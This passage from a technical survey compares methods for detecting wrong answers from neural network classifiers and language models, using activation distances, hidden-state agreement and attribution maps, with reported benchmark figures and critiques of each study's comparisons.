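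The last column assumes that the two classes are equally common and that each forms a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. Lee and colleagues point out that class probabilities then have the same form as a softmax. These probabilities depend on the difference between the two distances, whereas the Mahalanobis score is the smaller distance. The softmax would therefore confidently label an unfamiliar animal at (0, 2) a cat, but the distance score would show that the input is unusual. At (5, 0) the two classes are equally likely, yet the distance score is lower than at (0, 2). Many ordinary errors occur near such boundaries between classes, so the distance score misses evidence that softmax uses. The input at (0.2, 0.1) could be a dog that the network has misclassified as a cat, and neither score would flag it.

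The detector stores one mean per class and one matrix. For 100 classes and 768 activations, that is about 670,000 numbers, regardless of the number of training images. At test time, it needs only a few matrix multiplications.

Lee and colleagues tested the score on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images was 0.899 with maximum softmax probability and 0.939 with the plain Mahalanobis score. Two refinements raised it to 0.991. One alters each input slightly in the direction that reduces its distance, which requires a backward pass through the network. The other takes a weighted sum of scores from many layers, with the weights fitted on validation examples. None of these figures measures how well the scores detect wrong answers.

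### Nearest neighbours at every layer

A mean describes a class poorly if the class forms several separate clusters. Deep k-nearest neighbours keeps the individual training examples instead. Papernot and Frosst, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*, describe the procedure:

1. Run every training input through the network and store its activations at each of *L* layers, together with its label.
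2. For a new input, find the *k* training inputs with the most similar activations at each layer. This gives *L* × *k* labels.
3. For each possible class, count the neighbours that have a different label.
4. Make the same count for a separate set of calibration inputs, using their correct labels. The share of calibration inputs with a larger count than the new input is the *p*-value of that class.

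The method outputs the class with the highest *p*-value, and that value is the output's credibility. Suppose the method finds five neighbours at each of three layers, and 12 of the 15 are cats and three are dogs, so the count against "cat" is three. If 140 of 1,000 calibration inputs had more than three neighbours from a different class than their own, the credibility of "cat" is 0.14. The method's output can differ from the network's prediction, so a detector would use the *p*-value of the class that the network predicted.

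Papernot and Frosst gave images of printed letters to a network trained on handwritten digits. Softmax confidence was medium to high for many of them, while credibility was low for all. On traffic signs manipulated to cause errors, softmax confidence was mostly above 0.9 and credibility mostly around 0.2. An attacker who knows the method can produce a wrong answer with high credibility by altering an image until its first-layer activations resemble those of another class, though many of the altered images also become ambiguous to people.

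Scores that rely on storing every training example can need a lot of memory. In *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) give figures for a related score, distance-based surprise adequacy. This score divides the distance from a new input to the nearest training example of the same class by the distance from that example to its nearest neighbour in any other class. For 60,000 digit images with 1,600 activations each, one copy of the stored data takes 0.38 gigabytes, but a fast version that handles many inputs in parallel could need more than 98 gigabytes at its peak.

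Weiss and Tonella studied which unlabelled inputs people should label first to expose a model's failures. Using four tasks, eight test sets and 32,200 trained models, they compared several surprise scores, including Mahalanobis versions, with softmax scores and with neuron coverage, which counts how many neurons an input pushes into a chosen range. They confirmed an earlier finding that DeepGini, a measure of how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread, worked better than both surprise and coverage. Maximum softmax probability and entropy did as well as DeepGini. All three softmax scores take almost no computation, less than the activation statistics.

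### Stored patterns from right answers

*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) builds a separate monitor for each class. It runs all the training images of the class through the network and records the activations just before the logits. To save memory and remove outliers, it keeps only the most typical activations from the images that the network got right, up to 10% of the training data.

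SENA sets its threshold using two sets of distances: those among the stored activations, and those from the stored activations to the activations of training images that the network got wrong. The threshold is the mean of the distances in the range where the two sets overlap, plus one standard deviation. At test time, SENA averages the ordinary distance from the new activations to those stored for the predicted class, and flags the answer if the average exceeds the threshold. The only known errors it uses are from the training data. For 50,000 training images and 512 activations, it would store about 2.6 million numbers.

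This study, unlike the tests of unfamiliarity, counted a flag as correct only if the network's answer was wrong. It used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect flags and 0 for guessing. On CIFAR-10 mixed with unfamiliar scenes, SENA scored 0.80, compared with 0.52 for maximum softmax probability. SENA lost this advantage when the classes were familiar but the images were rotated. It scored 0.38 on CIFAR-10 and 0.27 on house numbers, while maximum softmax probability scored 0.37 and 0.31.

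Even the large differences are hard to interpret, because this coefficient depends on a single threshold. Ferreira and colleagues chose the softmax threshold on training data, where errors are few and confidence is often inflated. Softmax could have ranked the answers well and still scored badly with that threshold. The study's clearest result is that, on CIFAR-10, the activations for some errors were closer to those for correct answers than the activations for some correct answers were to each other.

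### Disagreement between layers

A network's intermediate layers sometimes indicate the correct class even when its final output is wrong. *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2021) uses this to detect errors with a system called SelfChecker. For every class and layer, the system estimates a density function by placing a small bell curve on each training example's activations and adding up the curves. Given a new input, it finds the class under which each layer's activations are most probable, and it raises an alarm if most layers' classes differ from the network's prediction. In one example, a network classifies a handwritten 6 as a 1, while the classes inferred from its three convolutional layers are 1, 6 and 6.

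Using every layer worked worse than using only some of them, so Xiao and colleagues search all combinations of layers for the one that best catches errors on 10,000 validation images. With 20 layers, there are about a million combinations for each class. The search happens only once, but it requires images on which the model's errors are already marked.

SelfChecker caught 60.56% of errors and falsely flagged 2.04% of correct answers, averaged over ten pairings of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, one network made 783 errors in 10,000 answers. SelfChecker caught about 386 of them and raised about 107 false alarms, so roughly 78% of its alarms were correct. SelfChecker took 35 milliseconds per check on average, while ConfidNet took about one millisecond.

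Xiao and colleagues did not compare SelfChecker with softmax at the same false-alarm rate. They argue that softmax is unreliable because 75% of this network's errors had a confidence above 0.7. That doesn't show that softmax ranks answers badly, since the correct answers may have had even higher confidence.

*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) presents MACS, which compares an input's activations across layers with the pattern typical of its predicted class. MACS compresses each layer's activations, groups them into clusters, and uses the labelled training images to record how often each class falls into each cluster. For a new input, the clusters at each layer give a probability for every class, and these probabilities form a map, layer by layer. MACS also stores a typical map for each class, computed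 from training images that the network classified correctly and confidently, so it needs no examples of errors. Its score is the cosine similarity between the new map and the typical map of the predicted class, and a low score suggests an error.

Capelli and colleagues tested a convolutional network (VGG16) and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-100. The table shows how well each score separated right from wrong answers on ordinary test images. It gives added time as a multiple of the network's own running time.

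| Score | AUROC, VGG16 | AUROC, ViT | Added time, VGG16 | Added time, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.87 | 0.90 | negligible | negligible |
| MACS | 0.83 | 0.87 | 2.8 | 0.95 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.46 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers, fitted to training errors | 0.61 | 0.56 | 25 | 47 |

The single-layer Mahalanobis score was worse than guessing on VGG16, and fitting a many-layer version to known errors didn't make it competitive. MACS came much closer to softmax. At a threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, MACS missed slightly fewer errors than softmax did, 63% against 65% on VGG16 and 55% against 57% on the transformer.

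Capelli and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for MACS over softmax on images manipulated to produce confident errors. Under one such attack, MACS had an AUROC of 0.78 on VGG16 and 0.85 on the transformer, compared with 0.51 and 0.56 for softmax. Under attacks that left the wrong class only slightly ahead, softmax did about as well as MACS or better. The activations therefore add most when something has made the output misleading, though deliberate attacks are a rather special case of this.

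### The gap between unusual and wrong

A natural image can also produce a confident error with ordinary activations. If a network has learned to recognise boats mainly by the water around them, it may classify a car in a flooded street as a boat, with activations typical of that class. Conversely, a network trained on photographs may correctly classify a drawing of a cat even though the drawing's activations are far from those of any photograph. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) therefore favours monitors that look for inputs on which the model is unreliable, whether or not they resemble the training data. Guérin and colleagues describe such inputs as outside the model's scope.

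Better distance formulas cannot fully close this gap. Li and colleagues argue that methods based on activations will always make some errors, even at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Only a few directions among the activations separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, and a model typically cannot identify those directions without examples of unfamiliar inputs.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) measured how much the choice of score depends on the task. They trained a convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on image datasets with 10 to 200 classes. They sorted unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups and used statistical tests to find which scores tied for best in each setting. Most of the scores don't need marked errors, but the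 researchers tuned the scores' settings on labelled validation data.

Scores computed from softmax probabilities detected ordinary errors best on both networks. Scores based on the geometry of the activations did better only when the images were less familiar, and mainly on the convolutional network. One of the best of these, class-typical matching, compares the direction of an input's activations with the typical directions of the classes. It contributed less on the transformer, where the more consistent scores were GradNorm, which uses the size of gradients, and a reconstruction error, which measures how poorly a compressed description of the training activations reproduces the new ones.

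Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to how training arranges the activations. In the convolutional network, each class nearly formed a tight cluster around its mean, and the means were evenly spaced, so unfamiliar inputs tended to fall in the gaps between clusters. The fine-tuned transformer kept more of the structure from its pretraining, and class means described its activations less well. So a distance that works on one network may fail on another that is just as accurate.

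Their tests on unfamiliar images, like those in FD-Shifts, leave out the familiar images that the network got wrong. Results also depend on the setting. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a 2025 benchmark of 14 medical datasets in which activation-based scores detected unfamiliar images better than probability-based scores in most scenarios. They also report that the Mahalanobis distance ran into numerical problems on a dataset with 1,000 classes.

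A lack of labels only partly explains the distance's weakness on ordinary errors. In *LogitDynamics*, Beigelman and Freiman (2026) computed Mahalanobis scores at the layers of a large vision transformer and trained a classifier to predict errors from them. Their own method also needs labeled errors. It attaches a small classifier to each layer, then trains an error detector on the logits of the predicted class and other high-scoring classes, along with measures of how often the leading class changes between layers. These inputs all come from a single run of the network. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing would score the same as the error rate.

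| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Mahalanobis, fitted to errors | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Largest final logits, fitted to errors | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| LogitDynamics | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Entropy needed no labeled errors and still did far better than the fitted distances. Beigelman and Freiman's LogitDynamics improved slightly on the final logits for two of the three datasets, so the layers did contain some extra information. But most of its performance was already available from the output.

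Another approach checks for particular features instead of overall typicality. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding an aircraft landing system's output when the internal features it normally relies on are absent. They may be absent even when the input looks normal and the output is confident. This comes closer to testing whether the network had grounds for its answer, but someone must first establish which features matter, and a feature may also respond to the wrong object. Mechanistic anomaly detection extends a similar idea to tasks that people cannot grade.

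### The spread of hidden states across repeated answers

A language model has no fixed set of classes, so there are no class means to store. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares a model's activations across several answers to the same question. Its score, EigenScore, measures how much the answers disagree, as semantic entropy does, but it uses the hidden states, so it doesn't need a second model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

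The method samples *K* answers, normally ten, and takes the hidden state at the last token of each from a layer halfway through the model. After subtracting from each vector the average of its own entries, it computes the products between all pairs of vectors. These form a *K* × *K* matrix *Σ*. The score is

EigenScore = (1/*K*) ln det(*Σ* + *αI*) = (1/*K*) Σᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ

where *I* is the identity matrix, *α* is 0.001 and the *λ*ᵢ are the eigenvalues of *Σ* + *αI*. The small constant prevents the logarithm of zero. Similar answers give one large eigenvalue and many close to zero, which makes the score low.

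For two answers whose vectors have length 1 after centring, the eigenvalues before adding *α* are 1 + *r* and 1 − *r*, where *r* is the cosine similarity of the vectors. Identical vectors score −3.11, vectors with a similarity of 0.9 score −0.83, and unrelated vectors score about 0. Computing semantic entropy would require putting the pair with a similarity of 0.9 in either one cluster or two.

EigenScore needs no labels and no stored training data. The matrix calculation is trivial, so nearly all the computation goes into generating ten answers. Chen and colleagues tested three open models on four question sets. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA-7B, counting an answer as correct if an automatic measure of its similarity in meaning to the reference answer was high enough.

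| Question set | Average token log-probability | Word overlap between answers | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| SQuAD | 0.575 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Natural Questions | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

Hidden states helped most on CoQA and SQuAD, where answers are longer and the same meaning can be worded in many ways. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, the average token log-probability of a single answer did slightly better than hidden states.

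The size of EigenScore's advantage depends on how one marks an answer as correct. On CoQA, Chen and colleagues also counted an answer as correct when its word overlap with the reference passed a threshold. With a lenient threshold of 0.3, EigenScore had an AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.758 for the overlap between sampled answers. With a strict threshold of 0.7, the AUROCs were 0.835 and 0.793. The models they tested are also old. In the PARALLAX study, label-free language-model detectors scored close to chance.

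Like other agreement scores, EigenScore misses errors that a model repeats consistently. Chen and colleagues try to reduce such errors by clipping extreme activations near the end of the network while it generates the answers. They store the activations of 3,000 recent tokens and clip each neuron's values at the highest and lowest 0.2%. This raised EigenScore's AUROC on LLaMA-7B from 0.793 to 0.804 on CoQA and from 0.759 to 0.765 on Natural Questions. These scores cover all errors, so they don't show how many of the consistently repeated ones the clipping helped detect.

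## Attribution maps turned into an error score

A doctor can judge from a saliency map whether a classifier relied on the right part of an X-ray, but an automatic detector has to reduce the map to a number, such as the share of the attribution that falls on the chest.

### How attribution methods work

The simplest attribution for a pixel is the gradient, the rate at which a class's logit changes as the pixel changes. The gradient can be close to zero even for an important pixel if the logit has levelled off. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual input. The attribution is this average multiplied by the difference between the pixel's actual and baseline values.

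LIME needs only the model's outputs. It hides random selections of the input's parts (words, or patches of an image), runs the model on each altered version, and fits a linear model to the results:

*g*(*z*) = *φ*₀ + Σᵢ *φ*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if part *i* is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and *φ*ᵢ is the part's attribution. SHAP can use the same linear form, but it weights the altered versions so that *φ*ᵢ approximates the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value is the average change in the output when part *i* joins the parts already visible, over every order in which the parts could appear.

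Suppose a spam filter scores a two-word message 0.2 with both words hidden, 0.5 with only "free" visible, 0.3 with only "prize" visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Revealing "free" raises the score by 0.3 when "prize" is hidden and by 0.6 when "prize" is visible, so its attribution is the average, 0.45. The same calculation gives "prize" an attribution of 0.25.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer divides the image into a coarse grid, and each of its channels has one activation per grid cell. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that channel, adds up the channels and keeps only the positive values.

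Attribution methods can produce different maps for the same answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many of their failures to choices that users leave unstated. Hiding words or pixels can produce inputs unlike any real ones, and the choice of baseline can change the result. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline give black pixels no attribution, even if a region's darkness matters to the answer. A detector may therefore flag a correct answer because its map is poor.

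### What a map adds to the class score

Many convolutional networks end with global average pooling, which averages each channel over the grid, followed by a linear layer that computes the logits from these averages. For one class, let *A*ₖ(*u*) be the activation of channel *k* in cell *u*, *w*ₖ the channel's weight, *b* a constant and *n* the number of cells. The logit is

*z* = *b* + Σₖ *w*ₖ (1/*n*) Σᵤ *A*ₖ(*u*)

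Changing the order of the sums gives

*z* = *b* + (1/*n*) Σᵤ *M*(*u*), where *M*(*u*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ(*u*)

*M* is the class activation map, and its average is the logit *z* minus a constant. The gradient of *z* with respect to any activation in channel *k* is *w*ₖ/*n*, so Grad-CAM produces the same map divided by *n*, with negative values set to zero.

On a grid of four cells, the maps (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both average 2, so they give the same logit. A detector that averaged the full map would only recover the logit. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* points out that the class score already summarises the evidence in the map, and only the map's spatial layout can add information.

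Integrated gradients and Shapley values similarly give attributions that add up to the model's output minus a reference value, which is the output for the baseline or the average output. In the spam example, 0.45 and 0.25 add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.9 and 0.2. A detector can again get this total from the output, so the attributions can help it only through how they divide the total.

### Stability and size

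Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, use attributions to decide which parts of an input to alter. Their method computes confidence in four steps:

1. Compute an attribution *A*ⱼ for every pixel *x*ⱼ.
2. Give each pixel a selection probability proportional to |*A*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ|.
3. Make many copies of the image, resetting selected pixels to their baseline values.
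4. Run the network on the copies and report the share that keep the original answer.

If the answer stays the same for 90 of 100 copies, the confidence is 0.9. The ratio *A*ⱼ/*x*ⱼ approximates the output's sensitivity to pixel *j* if the baseline is zero and the output is roughly linear in the pixels. The method needs no labels, training data or second model.

The method relies on the assumption that wrong answers depend on a few pixels with high attributions. In one example, a sticker made a network classify a photograph of a sailing boat as a banana. When Jha and colleagues masked the pixels with the highest attributions, the answer often changed back to the boat. The same masking did not change the answer for the photograph without the sticker.

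Jha and colleagues' evidence comes from manipulated and unfamiliar images. For a network trained on handwritten digits, their confidence score was above 0.85 on 70% of digits, 26% of images of printed letters and 19% of images of clothes. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore also flag 30% of ordinary digits, most of which such networks normally get right. The score fell along with accuracy as the digits were rotated further, but Jha and colleagues don't report how well it separates right from wrong answers on ordinary images.

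The number of pixels in an explanation is another error score that needs no labels. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, which explains a model's answer with a set of pixels that is enough to guarantee it. If these pixels stay fixed, no change to the others within a chosen limit can alter the answer, and removing any pixel from the set would break this guarantee. A program that proves properties of neural networks checks each candidate set.

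For a small network with 94% accuracy on handwritten digits, explanations averaged 177 of the 784 pixels for right answers and 399 for wrong ones. This is probably because misclassified images tend to be close to a boundary between classes, where small changes to many different pixels can change the answer. If so, explanation size measures something similar to the margin between the two leading classes.

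Wu and colleagues tested error detection on 500 right and 500 wrong answers, using digits and traffic signs. Explanation size was competitive with maximum softmax probability, but not clearly better. Classifiers that combined the two distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on traffic signs. It's unclear how much explanation size contributed without the accuracy of a classifier that uses confidence alone. The balanced sample makes detection look more useful than it would be at the digit network's actual error rate of 6%. The fastest version of VeriX+ took between half a minute and six minutes per image, on networks far smaller than those in practical use.

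### Attributions as inputs to a trained detector

A detector can also learn which attribution patterns accompany errors by training on answers marked right or wrong. Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, studied a language model that answers a question by selecting words from a passage. They trained the model on one question set, SQuAD, and applied it to three others. One of these, SQuAD-Adv, adds to each passage a misleading sentence that contains a wrong answer and shares many words with the question.

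Ye and Durrett used LIME or SHAP to give each word an attribution, then added up the attributions by type of word and by whether the word was in the question or the passage. For example, one total covers the proper nouns in the question. They expected a model that ignored these nouns to make more mistakes. They marked 500 answers from the new question set as right or wrong and trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict whether an answer was right.

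The comparison included a detector that used the same word types but no attributions, to isolate what the attributions add. The table shows the average quality of the accepted answers as coverage increases. Quality is an answer's word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | SQuAD-Adv | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest answer probability | 70.9 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
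| Trained on top five probabilities and text lengths | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| The same, plus word types | 77.4 | 77.6 | 76.6 |
| The same, plus LIME attributions | 83.9 | 78.7 | 78.2 |

Attributions improved on the other features by more than six points on passages with misleading sentences, but by only one or two on the other question sets. SHAP did slightly worse than LIME on all three. Ye and Durrett suggest that SHAP gives too much weight to versions of the text with only a few visible words, which may be meaningless. Both methods require running the model many times for each answer.

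*On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering* (2023) applies the idea to factual errors by language models. The study trains four classifiers, each on a different kind of evidence about the first token of the answer: its softmax probabilities, integrated-gradient attributions for the words of the question, attention scores, or activations. The attribution classifier is a recurrent network, which processes attributions one at a time, because questions vary in length. In preliminary experiments, using all the answer's tokens gave no meaningful improvement over using only the first. The study compares attributions with confidence and activations, but because the classifiers are separate, it doesn't measure how much adding attributions to the other evidence would improve detection.

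#### Distance from typical attributions

In *X-MAP*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare each message's attributions with those typical of correct answers. They trained simple spam filters and computed SHAP values for each message's words, phrases and structural features, such as length. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to group features that tend to contribute together into ten topics. A message's profile is the share of its attribution that goes to each topic.

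X-MAP computes one average profile for correctly identified spam and another for correctly identified legitimate messages. The error score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a new message's profile and the average profile for its predicted class. This measure is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With a logistic regression filter, the average divergence was 0.21 for correctly identified spam and 0.55 for legitimate text messages that the filter had labeled as spam.

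The best of eight versions of the score had an AUROC of 0.976 on messages that this filter called spam, outperforming detectors based on output probabilities. Those detectors generally did better on messages that the filters called legitimate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that X-MAP doesn't surpass the probability-based detectors overall, and they argue for it partly because its topics help people understand the errors.

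Zhang and colleagues also used X-MAP to reconsider answers that a probability-based detector had rejected, with the detector's threshold set to catch 95% of errors. For the logistic regression filter, X-MAP restored 94% of the correct answers that had been rejected, but also accepted 15% of the errors the detector had caught. Together, the two stages would still catch about 80% of all errors. For the naive Bayes filter, the same version of X-MAP restored 95% of the rejected correct answers but accepted 76% of the caught errors, so the two stages would catch only about 23% of all errors. Relaxing the first detector's threshold would also restore correct answers and miss more errors. Zhang and colleagues don't compare X-MAP with this simpler change, so the benefit of the second stage is uncertain.

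### Heatmaps in driving

In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a second network to predict a driving network's steering error from its saliency maps. The training labels were the differences between the driving network's steering angles and the correct ones. On roads that required steering angles of up to 30 degrees, the second network caught 42% of errors larger than five degrees, while a version trained on the camera images caught 18%. In the sharpest turns, both caught 68%. Mohseni and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for these figures and did not compare their method with a measure of the driving network's uncertainty.

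ThirdEye produces a heatmap for every camera frame and reduces it to one score, such as the average pixel value or a network's error in compressing and reconstructing the heatmap. The best version uses the heatmap's derivative, which measures how much it changes between frames. ThirdEye needs no examples of failure because it fits a distribution to scores from normal driving and raises an alarm when a new score is unusually high.

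*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared ThirdEye with uncertainty methods and SelfOracle in a driving simulator. The test included 265 failures in which the car left the track, some caused by bad weather or darkness and others by faults deliberately added to the driving network. The uncertainty score was the variance of the steering angles that several networks, or several dropout runs, produced for the same image. SelfOracle learns to reconstruct ordinary camera images and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. The table averages results for warnings one, two and three seconds before the car left the track.

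| Monitor | Failures caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 92% | 37% |
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% |

The ensembles caught 6 percentage points more failures than ThirdEye and 15 more than SelfOracle. ThirdEye's more serious weakness is that three in four of its alarms were false. ThirdEye was also about 105 times slower than the ensembles because it computed a heatmap for every frame.

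ThirdEye caught 95% of failures when the weather was normal and the driving network itself was faulty, while SelfOracle caught 57%, so the heatmaps contained information about the network that the camera images lacked. The 50-network ensemble caught slightly fewer failures (93%), but 98% of its alarms were right, compared with 43% of ThirdEye's.

The comparison was not entirely even, because Grewal and colleagues had to retrain the driving network to build the ensembles, while the other two monitors used the original network. They also reported each monitor's results at the alarm threshold where it performed best, so all the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

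### Chest X-rays at three hospital sites

In a November 2026 study, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested whether attributions add anything to confidence as a sign of error when a classifier moves to a new hospital. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then tested both on other NIH patients, on patients at Stanford, and on patients from two hospitals in Hanoi, which they treated as one site. Each model made 303,768 decisions on 25,554 X-rays, each decision being whether a particular finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, was present.

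The study's attribution score, anatomical enrichment, measures how concentrated a map is on the chest:

*E* = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the chest region covers)

If the chest covers half of the image and receives 80% of the attribution, *E* is 1.6. A uniform map gives an *E* of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image matters because hospitals frame their X-rays differently.

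For confidence, the researchers used the margin, which is the distance between the model's logit and the threshold for reporting a finding. They added a second measure, the difference between the model's probabilities for an X-ray and its mirror image. They specified three hypotheses before the analysis:

1. Maps for the same finding become less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
2. Maps for false positives are less concentrated than maps for true positives.
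3. Adding enrichment to the two confidence measures improves error detection at new hospitals.

The first hypothesis held for the convolutional network within individual findings. Its maps became less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. The transformer's maps became less concentrated for some findings and more concentrated for others.

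The main tests of the other two hypotheses covered the findings the models predicted to be present. Between 47% and 66% of these were false positives, depending on the model and site. The table gives the AUROC for detecting false positives using Grad-CAM maps. The last column shows the change from adding enrichment to the combined confidence measures, with weights fitted at NIH.

| Model and site | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
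|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| ViT, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| ViT, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| ViT, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

Enrichment was close to chance except for the convolutional network in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site. The margin was a modest but useful detector. In Hanoi, keeping the half of the convolutional network's positive findings with the largest margins reduced the share of false positives from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it to 50%.

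The pooling identity doesn't fully explain this failure. Enrichment depends on where the evidence is, and for positive findings it was nearly uncorrelated with the margin, so it could have added information. But the location of the evidence was only weakly related to correctness. A confident false positive results from strong apparent evidence of disease, and this evidence is usually in the chest, as it is for a true positive.

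#### The reversal in Hanoi

At NIH, the convolutional network made slightly more errors when its maps were more concentrated, after accounting for confidence, so the detector gave enrichment a small negative weight. In Hanoi, the network made fewer errors when its maps were more concentrated, so the weight had the wrong sign and made the detector worse. The relationship also reversed with LIME and SHAP maps, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector with labels from Hanoi, the weight became positive, but the gain of 0.009 was too small to distinguish from zero.

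Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. Within a single finding, enrichment was nearly useless at both sites, with a median AUROC of 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. But maps for an enlarged heart are typically more concentrated than maps for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung (the medians at NIH were 1.94 and 1.44). If a hospital's positive findings of an enlarged heart are mostly right and those of infiltration mostly wrong, enrichment will seem to detect errors when the two are pooled. At a hospital with the opposite pattern, wrong findings will tend to have higher enrichment than right ones. The sites also differed in label quality, since NIH's labels came from written reports and the others from agreement among radiologists.

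#### Missed findings and the limits of the test

Enrichment was more informative when the convolutional network reported no finding. Missed findings had more concentrated maps than correct negatives, presumably because the network detected some evidence of disease but not enough to cross the threshold. Treating high enrichment as a sign of a missed finding would give AUROCs of about 0.65 at NIH, 0.70 at Stanford and 0.78 in Hanoi. The margin already captured most of this information, and with weights from NIH, adding enrichment improved AUROC by at most 0.008 for either model. The study's only clear improvements required labels from the new site. With those labels, AUROC rose by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi.

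The study tested only one summary of each map, enrichment, which is fairly coarse because it can't distinguish the right part of the lung from the wrong part. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's positive findings had maps less concentrated on the chest than a uniform map, so there were few obvious cases of the network using the wrong part of the image. Other statistics, such as disagreement between attribution methods, might detect errors better.

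### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies used different baselines. Mohseni and colleagues compared saliency maps with camera images, while Jha and colleagues showed mainly that their score falls on inputs where accuracy is low. Neither result conflicts with the chest X-ray study, because neither group measured how much attributions add to confidence scores for detecting ordinary errors. In studies that included strong confidence or uncertainty scores, explanation size roughly matched them, and X-MAP and ThirdEye did not beat them overall.

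Ye and Durrett's gains are harder to dismiss because they compared their detector with both output probabilities and the same word types without attributions. But they trained it on 500 labelled answers from the new question set, whereas the main chest X-ray test used weights from the old hospital. When Ye and Durrett moved their detector between question sets, it sometimes failed too. After training on passages with misleading sentences, it scored 71.4 on HotpotQA, below the 75.7 from the highest answer probability, which needed no training. The detector transferred successfully in both directions between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but it beat the highest probability by only a little over one point.

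Local labels can't be the whole explanation, because they didn't help detect false positives in the chest X-ray study. The kind of error probably matters more, since a misleading sentence gives the model a specific wrong reason for its answer, which attributions can reveal. The gains were much smaller on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where the shift was more natural. Ye and Durrett's detector could also learn from many separate attribution totals, while enrichment reduces each map to one number.

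Local labels, when available, may have better uses. Ye and Durrett also fine-tuned the question-answering model itself on 500 examples from each new set and ranked its answers by their highest probability. This scored well above the attribution detector on SQuAD-Adv (92.7) and HotpotQA (82.5), but slightly below it on TriviaQA (77.6 against 78.7). Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using local labels to adjust decision thresholds and confidence scores.

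### Attribution shift across a population

Attributions can also show that a model is using its inputs differently across a whole population, even if they don't identify individual errors. *Explanation Shift* (2023) proposes comparing the distribution of Shapley values on new data with the distribution on the training data, which needs no labels from the new data. The Shapley values for an input add up to the model's prediction minus a constant, so any change in the distribution of predictions also changes the distribution of Shapley values.

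Attributions can change even when the distribution of predictions does not. Suppose a model adds two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. In the training data, *x*₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *x*₂ between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution as before, so a monitor that tracks only predictions would not detect the shift. The attributions change because most of the total now comes from *x*₁.

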